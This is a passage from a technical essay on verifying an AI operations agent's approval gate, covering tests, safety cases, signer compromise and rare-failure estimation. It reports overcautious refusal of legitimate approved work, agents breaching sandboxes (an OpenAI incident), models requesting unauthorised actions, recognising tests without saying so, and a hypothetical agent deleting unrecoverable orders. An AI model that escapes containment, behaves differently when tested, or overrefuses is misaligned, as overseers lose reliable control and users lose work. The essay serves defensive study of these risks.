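A team could make the same mistake by reusing the operations agent's gate. In the first service, every file under /srv/cache is a copy that the service can rebuild. Suppose the team installs the gate in a payments service that keeps unsent receipts in its cache. The code and tests are unchanged, and the tests still pass, but the agent can now delete the only copy of a receipt.

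To support the premise, the team can list the rules' assumptions, such as "the service can rebuild every cached file". Someone who runs the service should check the list before the first use and again whenever the team moves the gate. The Board recommended similar checks for Ariane's flight software, along with including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. A review can still miss a wrong assumption, as the Ariane reviews missed this one even though all the major partners took part.

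### Untested inputs and Dijkstra's remark

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One of his examples was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has $2^{54}$ possible pairs of inputs, and at tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that confidence in a program has to come from understanding its structure, because a tester who ignores that structure can only sample the program's behaviour.

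The remark doesn't apply where a test can try every input to deterministic code, because passing such a test shows that no wrong results exist. The loop over 125 combinations of approvals does this for its simplified model of three approvers. A loop can also quickly check all 172,801 possible ages of an approval, in whole seconds, from one day in the future to one day in the past. A 64-byte signature has $2^{512}$ possible values, which is too many to test, so the team has to rely on the mathematics of the scheme and on published test vectors.

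Even an exhaustive test assumes that nothing outside the listed inputs affects the result, and whether that is true depends on how the program is written. Suppose a programmer makes the gate faster by storing its last verdict and returning it whenever the approvals are the same. The gate could then return "allow" after the approvals' ten-minute limit has expired. A test that creates a fresh gate for each of the 125 combinations would not catch this error. Testing every pair of consecutive combinations takes 15,625 runs, and testing every sequence of three takes almost two million, but neither would reveal the error unless the test also advanced the clock between calls.

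A better solution is to forbid the gate from keeping memory between calls, as Microsoft's specification does. Tests of single calls then cover every sequence of calls, as long as the harness supplies the right state each time. The gate should also be short enough for a second engineer to read in full and confirm that it contains no special case that the test inputs would miss, such as a debugging rule for one engineer's name. For longer code, a machine-checked proof can confirm this instead.

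### The code and settings that actually run

Ariane's engineers also ran many simulations of the complete flight, with much of the real equipment connected. They replaced the two inertial reference units with software simulators, which served as mocks. The project had originally planned to include the real units but changed the plan in 1992, partly because the units had already passed their own tests and partly because artificial signals would not have been precise enough to test the navigation software.

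The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units for the new rocket. These simulations could have revealed the fault if they had used the real units instead of simulators.

An agent's tests can also miss a live fault because the live server is set up differently from the test environment. The server may load an older version of the signature library, read the rota from a different address, or still have a debugging setting that turns the gate off. The team can rule out some of these differences by testing the finished software package, deploying that same package, and checking at start-up that its hash matches the tested package's.

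The hash doesn't cover settings stored outside the package, so the harness can also test the live gate at every startup. It could submit one expired and one valid approval for a harmless action, such as updating a test record, and start only if the gate rejects the expired approval and accepts the valid one. If somebody can change the settings while the agent is running, the harness has to repeat the check after each change.

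### Routes that nobody listed

The earlier tests of complete mediation try only the routes that people listed, and a capable model may find one they didn't think of. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

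Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (Reuters, 23 October 2026) that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The evaluators announced this three weeks after OpenAI had resumed training with tighter controls. OpenAI's research systems are far larger than one operations agent, so a small harness is unlikely to have as many flaws. But the case shows that outside testers can find vulnerabilities that a well-funded team has missed.

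When a search finds no new route around the gate, the strength of that evidence depends on how skilled the people or models searching were and how much time they had. The team gets stronger evidence by removing the routes, giving the database password and the permission to delete files only to the small program that contains the gate. A test can then try, from every other part of the harness, to switch the database and delete a file, and check that the database or operating system blocks both attempts. The remaining risk is a flaw in the operating system, the database or the small program.

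### Keys, clocks, signers and the authority cut

The tests use fixed keys and set the time themselves, but the live gate depends on real keys and a real clock. If the server's clock runs an hour slow, the gate accepts approvals for an hour after they expire. The harness can compare its clock with two outside sources and refuse to switch databases when they disagree. The team can record who holds each key and rehearse a theft to measure how quickly it can revoke a stolen key.

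Signers are harder to check because a signer can be dishonest or mistaken even when nothing is wrong with the keys. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much protection valid approvals give in that case. Its running example is a $100 expense claim. One agent passes on a message that somebody has approved the claim, certain people or services are allowed to sign approvals, and another agent asks a payment tool to pay. Zhu and colleagues describe these as three separate structures, because an agent can deliver an approval without having the right to sign one, or request a payment without having the right to authorise it.

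The payment tool receives a proof $\pi$, which is a set of signed approvals for an action $x$. It accepts the proof if

$$\mathrm{Bind}_x(\pi) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Fresh}(\pi) \;\wedge\; \exists\, Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x : Q \subseteq S(\pi)$$

The first condition requires the approvals to match this exact action, and the second requires them to be recent enough. In the third, $S(\pi)$ is the set of distinct people or services with a genuine signature in the proof, and $\mathcal{Q}_x$ lists the groups that may authorise the action. Every member of at least one of those groups must have signed. For the database switch, the groups are Asha and Tomas, Asha and Mei, and Tomas and Mei.

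The authority cut is the size of the smallest such group:

$$\kappa(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

One compromised signer can authorise a false claim if a single signature is enough. Two must be compromised under a two-of-three rule, or under a rule that names two particular signers who must both approve.

The measure assumes that each signer controls a separate key that nobody else can forge or share. It also assumes that honest signers do not sign false claims without support, that compromised signers will sign anything, and that the tool cannot look up the truth itself.

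The assumption about honest signers is doubtful for the operations agent, because one wrong summary from the model can mislead two engineers at once. The authority cut is still two, but a false claim can be approved without anyone stealing a key. The team can make this less likely by giving approvers a view of the database's condition that doesn't depend on the model's summary.

### Requests and commits in four models

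Zhu and colleagues tested models on invented tasks like the expense claim. Each task has two versions, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. The model receives the same text in both, so it can't distinguish them, and the experiment measures how readily it acts on that text. The model can request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

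In one experiment, with 48 tasks, each of four models faced 240 trials in which the claim was false and the approvals were invalid.

| Model | Requested the protected action | Action took effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the tool's design. The tool carries out the action only if the proof meets all three conditions, and in these trials no proof did, so nothing the model wrote could change the outcome. The request rates, by contrast, are measurements of the models and could change with other tasks. The percentages correspond to 257 requests, so the experiment also served as an integration test of the gate. It could have exposed a missing check or an open route, but it doesn't show how the gate would handle kinds of invalid approval that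 it never received.

A false claim with enough valid signatures passes for the same reason, since the acceptance rule does not check whether a claim is true. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with Llama on 80 tasks. No false claim led to a committed action when there were fewer compromised signers than the authority cut, but all of them did once the number reached the cut.

The 100% rate in that experiment partly reflects the choice of model. Claude and Nemotron failed preliminary behaviour checks, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks excluded cautious models. A cautious model might not have requested the action even with valid approvals, but the gate would have accepted the proof from any model that did.

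Caution can also block legitimate work. In a separate experiment, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims under a two-of-three rule. The gate was probably not the cause, since Llama completed every true task under the same rule. When two compromised signers supplied valid approvals for a false claim, Claude requested the action in 3.3% of trials under the two-of-three rule and in 33.3% under a rule that required two particular signers. The authority cut is two under both rules, so the difference must come from how the model responded.

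For the operations agent, such a low rate would mean that it almost never requests a switch that two engineers have approved. Tests for unauthorised actions would not reveal this, since an agent that does nothing passes them all.

After each of the 257 rejections, the researchers gave the model a reliable, up-to-date account of the state and asked again. The model chose a safe step all 257 times. Because it had that account, the result doesn't show how it would respond to a rejection alone. The result does suggest that it would be useful for the operations agent to send the current state of the database along with the reason for rejecting a request.

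The study also gives reasons not to leave the checking to the model. A model can notice an old date in the text, but it can't see that a signature is mathematically wrong. Zhu and colleagues tried ten kinds of change to the proofs on 30 tasks. Only one, reusing an old approval, greatly reduced requests in at least three models. The reduction was 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron, but only 3.3 for Llama.

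Evidence about a message's source changed how often some models acted on claims, but it did not help them tell true claims from false ones. In one experiment, authenticated approvals made Claude and Nemotron at least 33 percentage points more likely to act on false claims, and increased action on true claims by similar amounts. In another, Nemotron acted on 50.0% of unsigned false claims, 83.3% of false claims with metadata that gave no authority, and none of those with a verified identity. Llama acted on 98.3% of unsigned false claims.

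The researchers also varied the path a message took between agents. When the final text stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect. When agents could rewrite the message, the results differed by model. In one setting with GPT-5.4, false claims led to committed actions 33.3 percentage points less often on one route than on another, but with Llama they did so 6.7 points more often on that same route.

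Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are artificial and don't show how often such failures occur in deployed systems. They also note that the experiments cover different sets of models and that an attempt to test all three structures together failed its validity checks. The guarantee assumes separately controlled keys, honest signing by everyone who isn't compromised, correct binding, a trustworthy verifier and complete mediation. The experiments don't test whether these conditions hold in practice, so any team that relies on the result has to establish them for its own system.

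### A small gate inside a larger system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety belongs to a whole system and that engineers can't establish it by examining the parts separately. An accident can happen even when every part meets its requirements. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal for them, and that the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

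The operations agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose a queue delivers Asha's approval one second after it expires. The queue has met its delivery target and the gate correctly rejects the approval, but the service stays down until somebody wakes her again.

The argument for a small verified gate is that it limits what any model can do. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, request rates ranged from 0% to 54.2%, but no invalid request took effect. A team can therefore replace the model and keep this limit, as long as the new model gains no other route to the action. Evaluating the current model can't give the same assurance, because the next one may behave differently.

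The two views can be reconciled. Leveson treats safety as enforcing constraints on a system's behaviour, and a gate enforces one such constraint. But it doesn't prevent harmful actions that the rules permit, or harm from delay. Whether the gate works as intended also depends on things outside its code, such as whether the rule is suitable, whether there are other routes to the database and whether the signers are honest. If the team has evidence for all five premises, it can reasonably claim that no database switch happens without valid signatures from two current on-call engineers. The claim that the agent is safe is much broader and needs an analysis of the whole system.

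### Test results in a safety case

Engineers in other industries, including aviation and nuclear power, set out such arguments in a safety case. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) describes this as a report that explains, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find significant limitations in how AI alignment research has used safety cases so far.

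In a safety case, test results are evidence for particular claims within the argument. Since the context can change, the team should also record which events make the evidence out of date. For the database switch, its records could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence on file | Event that requires new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three approvals is the right rule for this service | A review by the engineers who run the service | The gate moves to another service |
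| The gate applies the rule to every input | Exhaustive tests, signature vectors and a second engineer's reading of the code | A change to the gate or its libraries |
| The live gate is the tested one | Matching hashes and the start-up check | A new release or a change of settings |
| No other route reaches the database | Tests of permissions and a report from outside testers | A new tool or a more capable model |
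| Keys, clocks and signers are as assumed | Key records, clock comparisons and a rehearsed theft | A reported theft or a change to the rota |

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases for training as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

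For containment, OpenAI asks for evidence from repeated attacks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandboxes, the research infrastructure and the network perimeter, and then close the gaps they find. They should also test every service the model could touch during training, even a cache of web pages. Because attacks can reveal new routes, this evidence mainly supports the claim that no unlisted route exists. Unit tests support that claim least well, since they confirm only that known routes are blocked.

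Unit tests suit some of OpenAI's other proposals better. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes a rule that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A test can raise an alert, move a simulated clock past the deadline and check that the run stops. OpenAI also proposes that several senior reviewers should each be able to veto a run. If the harness enforces this by requiring every reviewer's approval, the authority cut equals the number of reviewers. If it treats silence as consent, a run could start with no approvals, so a test should cover the case where a reviewer never answers.

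These guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment, so they don't directly apply to a team that runs a finished model in an operations agent. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it requires a safety review before its own models move from research to internal use, and another before public release.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* raises the objection that asking people to build an argument for safety encourages motivated reasoning. A team that wants to launch its agent on Friday will tend to look for evidence that supports the launch. The Ariane project had extensive reviews and documentation, but the rocket still launched with a wrong assumption in place. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended including reviewers from outside the project and having them examine the substance of each argument, rather than only confirm that the checks had been done.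 For each claim in the operations agent's table, an engineer from another team could try to describe a situation in which it is false. For each plausible situation, the team would then add a test, change the rule, or record a risk that the gate doesn't cover.

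## What the tests leave unknown about the model in a novel incident

The five premises support a claim about actions the rules forbid. In a novel incident, the harmful action may be one the rules allow, and whether the agent takes it depends on the model. The unit tests give no evidence about that choice because they either replace the model with a mock or leave it out.

### Why a mock reveals nothing about the model

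The `ScriptedModel` in the database test always requests a switch to the backup. If the team replaced the live model with a much worse one, the test would give the same result, because it never calls the live model. For any two models A and B,

$$P(\text{tests pass} \mid \text{live model is A}) = P(\text{tests pass} \mid \text{live model is B})$$

The test suite is equally likely to pass whether the model would behave well or badly in a novel incident. By Bayes' rule, a pass therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how the model would behave.

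A programmer may copy the mock's reply from the log of a real run. The log shows that the model wrote that reply once, and the test adds no further evidence about the model. One log entry doesn't show how often the model writes that reply or what it would write during a different outage.

### An outage that nobody foresaw

Suppose the agent belongs to an online shop. Three weeks before the outage, a developer changed the shop's order service so that it saves new orders as files in /srv/cache/pending whenever the database is too slow, and copies them to the database later. The developer chose that directory because the service could already write there, and didn't think to tell the team that runs the agent.

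At 02:10 an alert reports that the main database is slow and the disk is almost full. By 02:30 the "pending" directory under /srv/cache holds 1,400 paid orders that exist nowhere else. The model's instructions describe everything under /srv/cache as safe to delete, which was true when the team wrote them. The model finds that "pending" is the fastest-growing directory and requests the deletion of its files. The gate allows this because the files are inside /srv/cache. The disk has space again, the alert clears, and the log records a successful turn, but the shop no longer has a record of what those customers bought.

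Every unit test would pass if the team ran the suite during this outage. The mistaken assumption is that the service can rebuild every cached file, which stopped being true when the developer changed the order service. The team had planned to review that assumption whenever it moved the gate, but the gate hadn't moved.

A careful model might have opened one of the files, or looked into why a cache was growing while the database was slow. Only runs of the real model can show how often it would do either.

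### Four gaps that correct checks leave open

Deleting the orders is permitted but wrong in this situation. Other things could also go wrong during the same outage, even though all three safety checks work.

Permitted steps can be harmful in combination. Suppose the order service keeps pending orders both in memory and in files. Deleting the files alone does no lasting harm, because the service can write them again from memory, and restarting the service is harmless while the files exist, because it reloads the orders from them. But if the agent deletes the files and then restarts the service, the orders are lost.

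The approvers can receive a false claim that looks true. The model reports that the backup database is up to date and cites a health report from midnight, but the backup stopped receiving new data at 01:40. Asha and Tomas both sign, and the shop moves to a database that lacks every order since then. The second signature adds little protection because both engineers relied on the same report.

The agent can also fail to act when action is needed, and tests for forbidden actions would all still pass. For example, it might keep asking for more log lines until the disk is full and the order service can't save anything.

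The team could write a deterministic rule for each of these cases, but every rule leaves something to judgement:

| Gap | A possible rule | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted action that is wrong here | Delete a file only if another system holds a copy | Whether the service can manage without the file during the outage |
| Permitted steps that are harmful together | Don't restart a service within ten minutes of deleting its files | Combinations that nobody has thought of |
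| A false premise put to the approvers | Measure how far the backup is behind, and reject a switch if it is more than a minute | Whether the approvers lack some other important fact |
| Failure to act | Wake an engineer if the disk stays above 95% for five minutes | What to do about the disk |

The deletion rule is the most useful of the four because it isn't limited to orders. It would also protect customers' uploads, unsent receipts and anything else someone later puts in the cache. A rule that blocked only /srv/cache/pending would fail as soon as a developer chose another directory.

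Combinations of actions are harder to cover. An agent with 20 kinds of action has 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 sequences of three. A team could review the pairs in a few days, but not the longer sequences. The harm in a sequence may also depend on a detail of some other service, as it does here.

The team can also reduce the need for foresight by making actions reversible. If the harness moved files to another disk for a day before deleting them, the engineers could restore the orders in the morning, whatever caused the mistake. A unit test can check that the files are still there. This doesn't work for every action, since nobody can recall data the agent has sent to an outside service.

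### What clean runs of the real model show

To learn how the model behaves, the team has to run it. In a sampled evaluation, the team puts the real model in a simulated outage many times and counts the runs in which it does harm. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

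$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The team would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower that upper limit to 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be far below the limit, but the runs can't establish that. A model that does harm once in 1,000 outages has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

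The calculation applies only to incidents like the simulated ones. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten outages with 30 runs each. They are strong evidence about those ten outages but much weaker evidence about an eleventh. If the team had picked the ten at random from all possible outages, the model might fail every time in up to 26% of the others, because ten random picks would miss a group of that size 5% of the time. In practice, teams simulate the outages they can imagine, so even that figure is too optimistic for an outage like the one with the pending orders.

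Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the same formula to show how quickly testing becomes impractical. They worked at NASA, where flight software was typically required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours, so engineers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure.

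Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. An operations agent may qualify. If it handles one outage a week and a simulated outage takes five minutes, 30,000 runs take 2,500 hours, or about a day on 100 machines. A team with the budget could therefore test to a limit of 1 in 10,000, as long as a program can judge the outcomes. Testing to a limit of one in a billion would take about 285 years on the same machines. Either test is useful only if the simulations include the outages that matter.

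### Noticing when the agent gets worse

Sampled runs are better suited to comparing two versions of an agent. *AgentAssay*, a technical report from March 2026, gives the example of a support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right department on Monday. By Wednesday, the model's provider has changed the model without notice and the agent sends 71% to the right department, though every unit test of the harness would still pass.

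The method has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose the team requires a success rate of 85% and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the true rate could be above or below 85% and the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes. To save money, a sequential version of the test checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

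The experiments covered five models and three kinds of task, with 7,605 runs that cost $227. Sequential testing needed 22 runs, compared with 100 for the fixed design. Twenty-two runs are enough to detect a large drop, such as the ten percentage points in the paper's worked examples, but 22 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 13%.

The paper also describes a "fingerprint" of each run, which summarises features such as the tools the agent used and the length of its replies. Tests based on fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time, while tests based on success rates detected none. But the success rate stayed at 100% throughout, so there was no loss of quality to detect, and a change in a fingerprint may be harmless. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still in preparation.

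### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some researchers try to estimate rare failures without waiting for them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's reply varies, so each input has its own probability $p$ of producing a particular bad reply. Even when no bad reply appears in testing, some inputs come closer to producing one than others. They convert each probability into a score,

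$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and use a result from the statistics of extreme values: the highest score among $n$ inputs often grows in a straight line with $\log n$. They fit the line to the ten riskiest inputs in a small test and extend it to a much larger number.

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 inputs to forecast the risk from the riskiest input among 90,000. The true risk was within a factor of ten of the forecast in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across all the sizes of input sets they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

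A team could apply this to 1,000 simulated outages by estimating how likely the model is to request a harmful deletion in each one. But the forecast assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the tested ones, and the outage with the pending orders is a different kind of input. Jones and colleagues studied only an increase in the number of inputs, and they note that users may put models to new uses.

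Later work measures the risk of a single input more cheaply, through importance sampling. Researchers make an altered model that misbehaves more often, sample its replies $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a hundredth of a failure.

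*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. It also shows that testing one reply per input can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most probable reply, but to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low figure for one version of the 02:10 alert may not hold for another.

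Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, create the altered model by reversing the effect of safety training. In one test case that would matter for a gate, a model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing anything through its running time, and it fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. Two thousand runs typically show no failures. With about 1,000 labelled runs of the altered model, they could estimate failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method needs the model's token probabilities from before and after the training, which a team that rents its model through an online service usually can't get.

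*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) covers the rarest events so far, with probabilities down to one in a billion. It gives a series of tool calls that deletes important data as an example of an event a developer would want to measure. Its experiments used simpler events in text from two small models, because checking the estimates required knowing the true probabilities.

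These methods have limits that matter in a novel incident. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods typically look for specific features of the output, keep the input fixed, or need access to the model's internals. A team also has to define a failure before it can estimate how often it happens. In 2026, OpenAI, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, all reported that agents had taken actions their testers had not anticipated. A team can partly address this by defining failures broadly, for example as "any loss of data that exists nowhere else", but it still has to simulate a situation where the loss could happen.

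### Models that recognise a test

A simulated outage also has to look real to the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Depending on the group, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. A simulated outage could have similar signs, such as a server called "test-db" or a log that begins two minutes before the alert.

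A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of runs in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A team that searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about testing would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

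Researchers have therefore looked in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could use activations to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with moderate success. But a difference between two sets of prompts doesn't show whether the model took a particular prompt for a test.

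Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention this belief in its reasoning. They then applied three families of detection methods to the model's activations from before the symbol appeared, and none predicted it reliably. However, the symbol is an imperfect label for the belief. On a set of tests for misaligned agents, the original model had remarked on the purpose of the evaluation in 13.5% of runs, while the trained model used the symbol in at most 0.4%. The negative result may therefore be weaker evidence about agents than about exam questions, where the symbol was common.

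The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In some studies reviewed by Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often a model acted covertly, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. For the operations agent, clean runs alone can't rule out that the model inspects files carefully in the simulation but less carefully on the live server at two in the morning.

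One remedy is to build the tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified these as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. The researchers used the replies to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast, for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was too low by a factor of 21. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates had changed noticeably.

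Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools and gave it the original run, the code from that time, a collection of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick the real run out of a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% with a plain imitation. The operations team could replay its past outages in the same way. But Williams and colleagues warn that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, and that old conversations may not reveal the risks of a new ability. Past outages have the same limitation because they all took place before the developer changed the order service.

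### What a regression test secures after an incident

After losing the orders, the team would add a rule to the gate and a regression test, which checks that a fault it has fixed does not return. In this version, the gate also receives a list of files that another system holds:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("file, has_copy, expected", [
    ("cache/thumbnails/old.jpg", True, True),
    ("cache/pending/order-1001.json", False, False),
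    ("cache/receipts/88.pdf", False, False),
])
def test_only_copies_may_be_deleted(srv, file, has_copy, expected):
    copies = {srv / file} if has_copy else set()
    assert may_delete(srv / file, root=srv / "cache",
                      copies=copies) == expected
```

The second row is the incident itself, and the third represents the rest of its class, the other files that exist only in the cache. As long as the test passes and the live gate is the one tested, the agent can't delete such a file through the gate, whichever model the team uses. The protection depends on how well the team has described the class. If the test had only the second row, a programmer could make it pass by blocking the directory "pending".

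The test doesn't check that the list of copies is correct. If the list is an hour old, or includes a copy on the same failing disk, the gate will allow the wrong deletion. The rule also does nothing about a misleading report to the approvers or an agent that waits too long.

If the team changes the model's instructions instead of the gate, a single replay of the outage shows very little, because the model might have behaved well by chance. The team has to replay the outage many times, and the 3/N limit applies again. The team should also vary the directory names and the wording of the alert, since a model may handle the famous outage correctly but still make the original mistake in a slightly different one.

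Fixing incidents improves an agent, but more and more slowly. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose chance of failure per input was 98% after its first fix and 0.08% after its sixth. The remaining faults in such a program rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find than the last. Butler and Finelli calculated that this program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement for flight software, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. An operations agent may not even improve steadily, because a new model or a change in another service can introduce new faults.

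### Rehearsals, staged release and human review

The team needs other ways to find failures it hasn't thought of. In a rehearsed outage, engineers deliberately break a copy of the service and let the real agent respond, with real people approving its requests. The rehearsal is most useful if someone outside the team designs it, because the team will tend to rehearse outages its rules already cover. A developer from the order service might have suggested a slow database and a full disk, and the team would have discovered the loss of the orders on a copy. Rehearsals can also expose a misleading summary or a slow response, which tests of the gate can't. But they are expensive, and even twelve clean rehearsals in a year would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 22%, so they are useful for finding new kinds of failure rather than measuring how often failures happen.

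A staged release exposes the agent to real outages while limiting the damage. At first, the harness could record the model's requests without carrying them out, and an engineer would handle the outage as before. Next, the agent might clear the cache of one unimportant service, and only later work on the order service. Real outages can involve changes that nobody told the team about, and they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Jones and colleagues also suggest small trial releases as a source of realistic test inputs.

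During the recording stage, the outage develops according to the engineer's actions, so the team can't see what the agent would have done after its first request, and harmful combinations may not appear. At one real outage a week, collecting 300 also takes almost six years, and the team will have changed the model many times by then.

Of the three, only human review can stop a harmful action during the outage in which it first comes up. An engineer would probably have refused if shown "delete 1,400 files named order", but would probably have agreed if shown only the model's summary, "clear 40 GB of cache".

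Review also takes time during an outage, and if nobody answers, it can make the agent more likely to fail to act. To limit approval fatigue, the team could require review only for actions that can't be undone and let the agent take other actions alone. The next morning, somebody could read the logs of a few outages that appeared to go well. The log of the 02:10 outage recorded a success, but a reader who checked what had been in the deleted files would have found the problem before customers began to complain.
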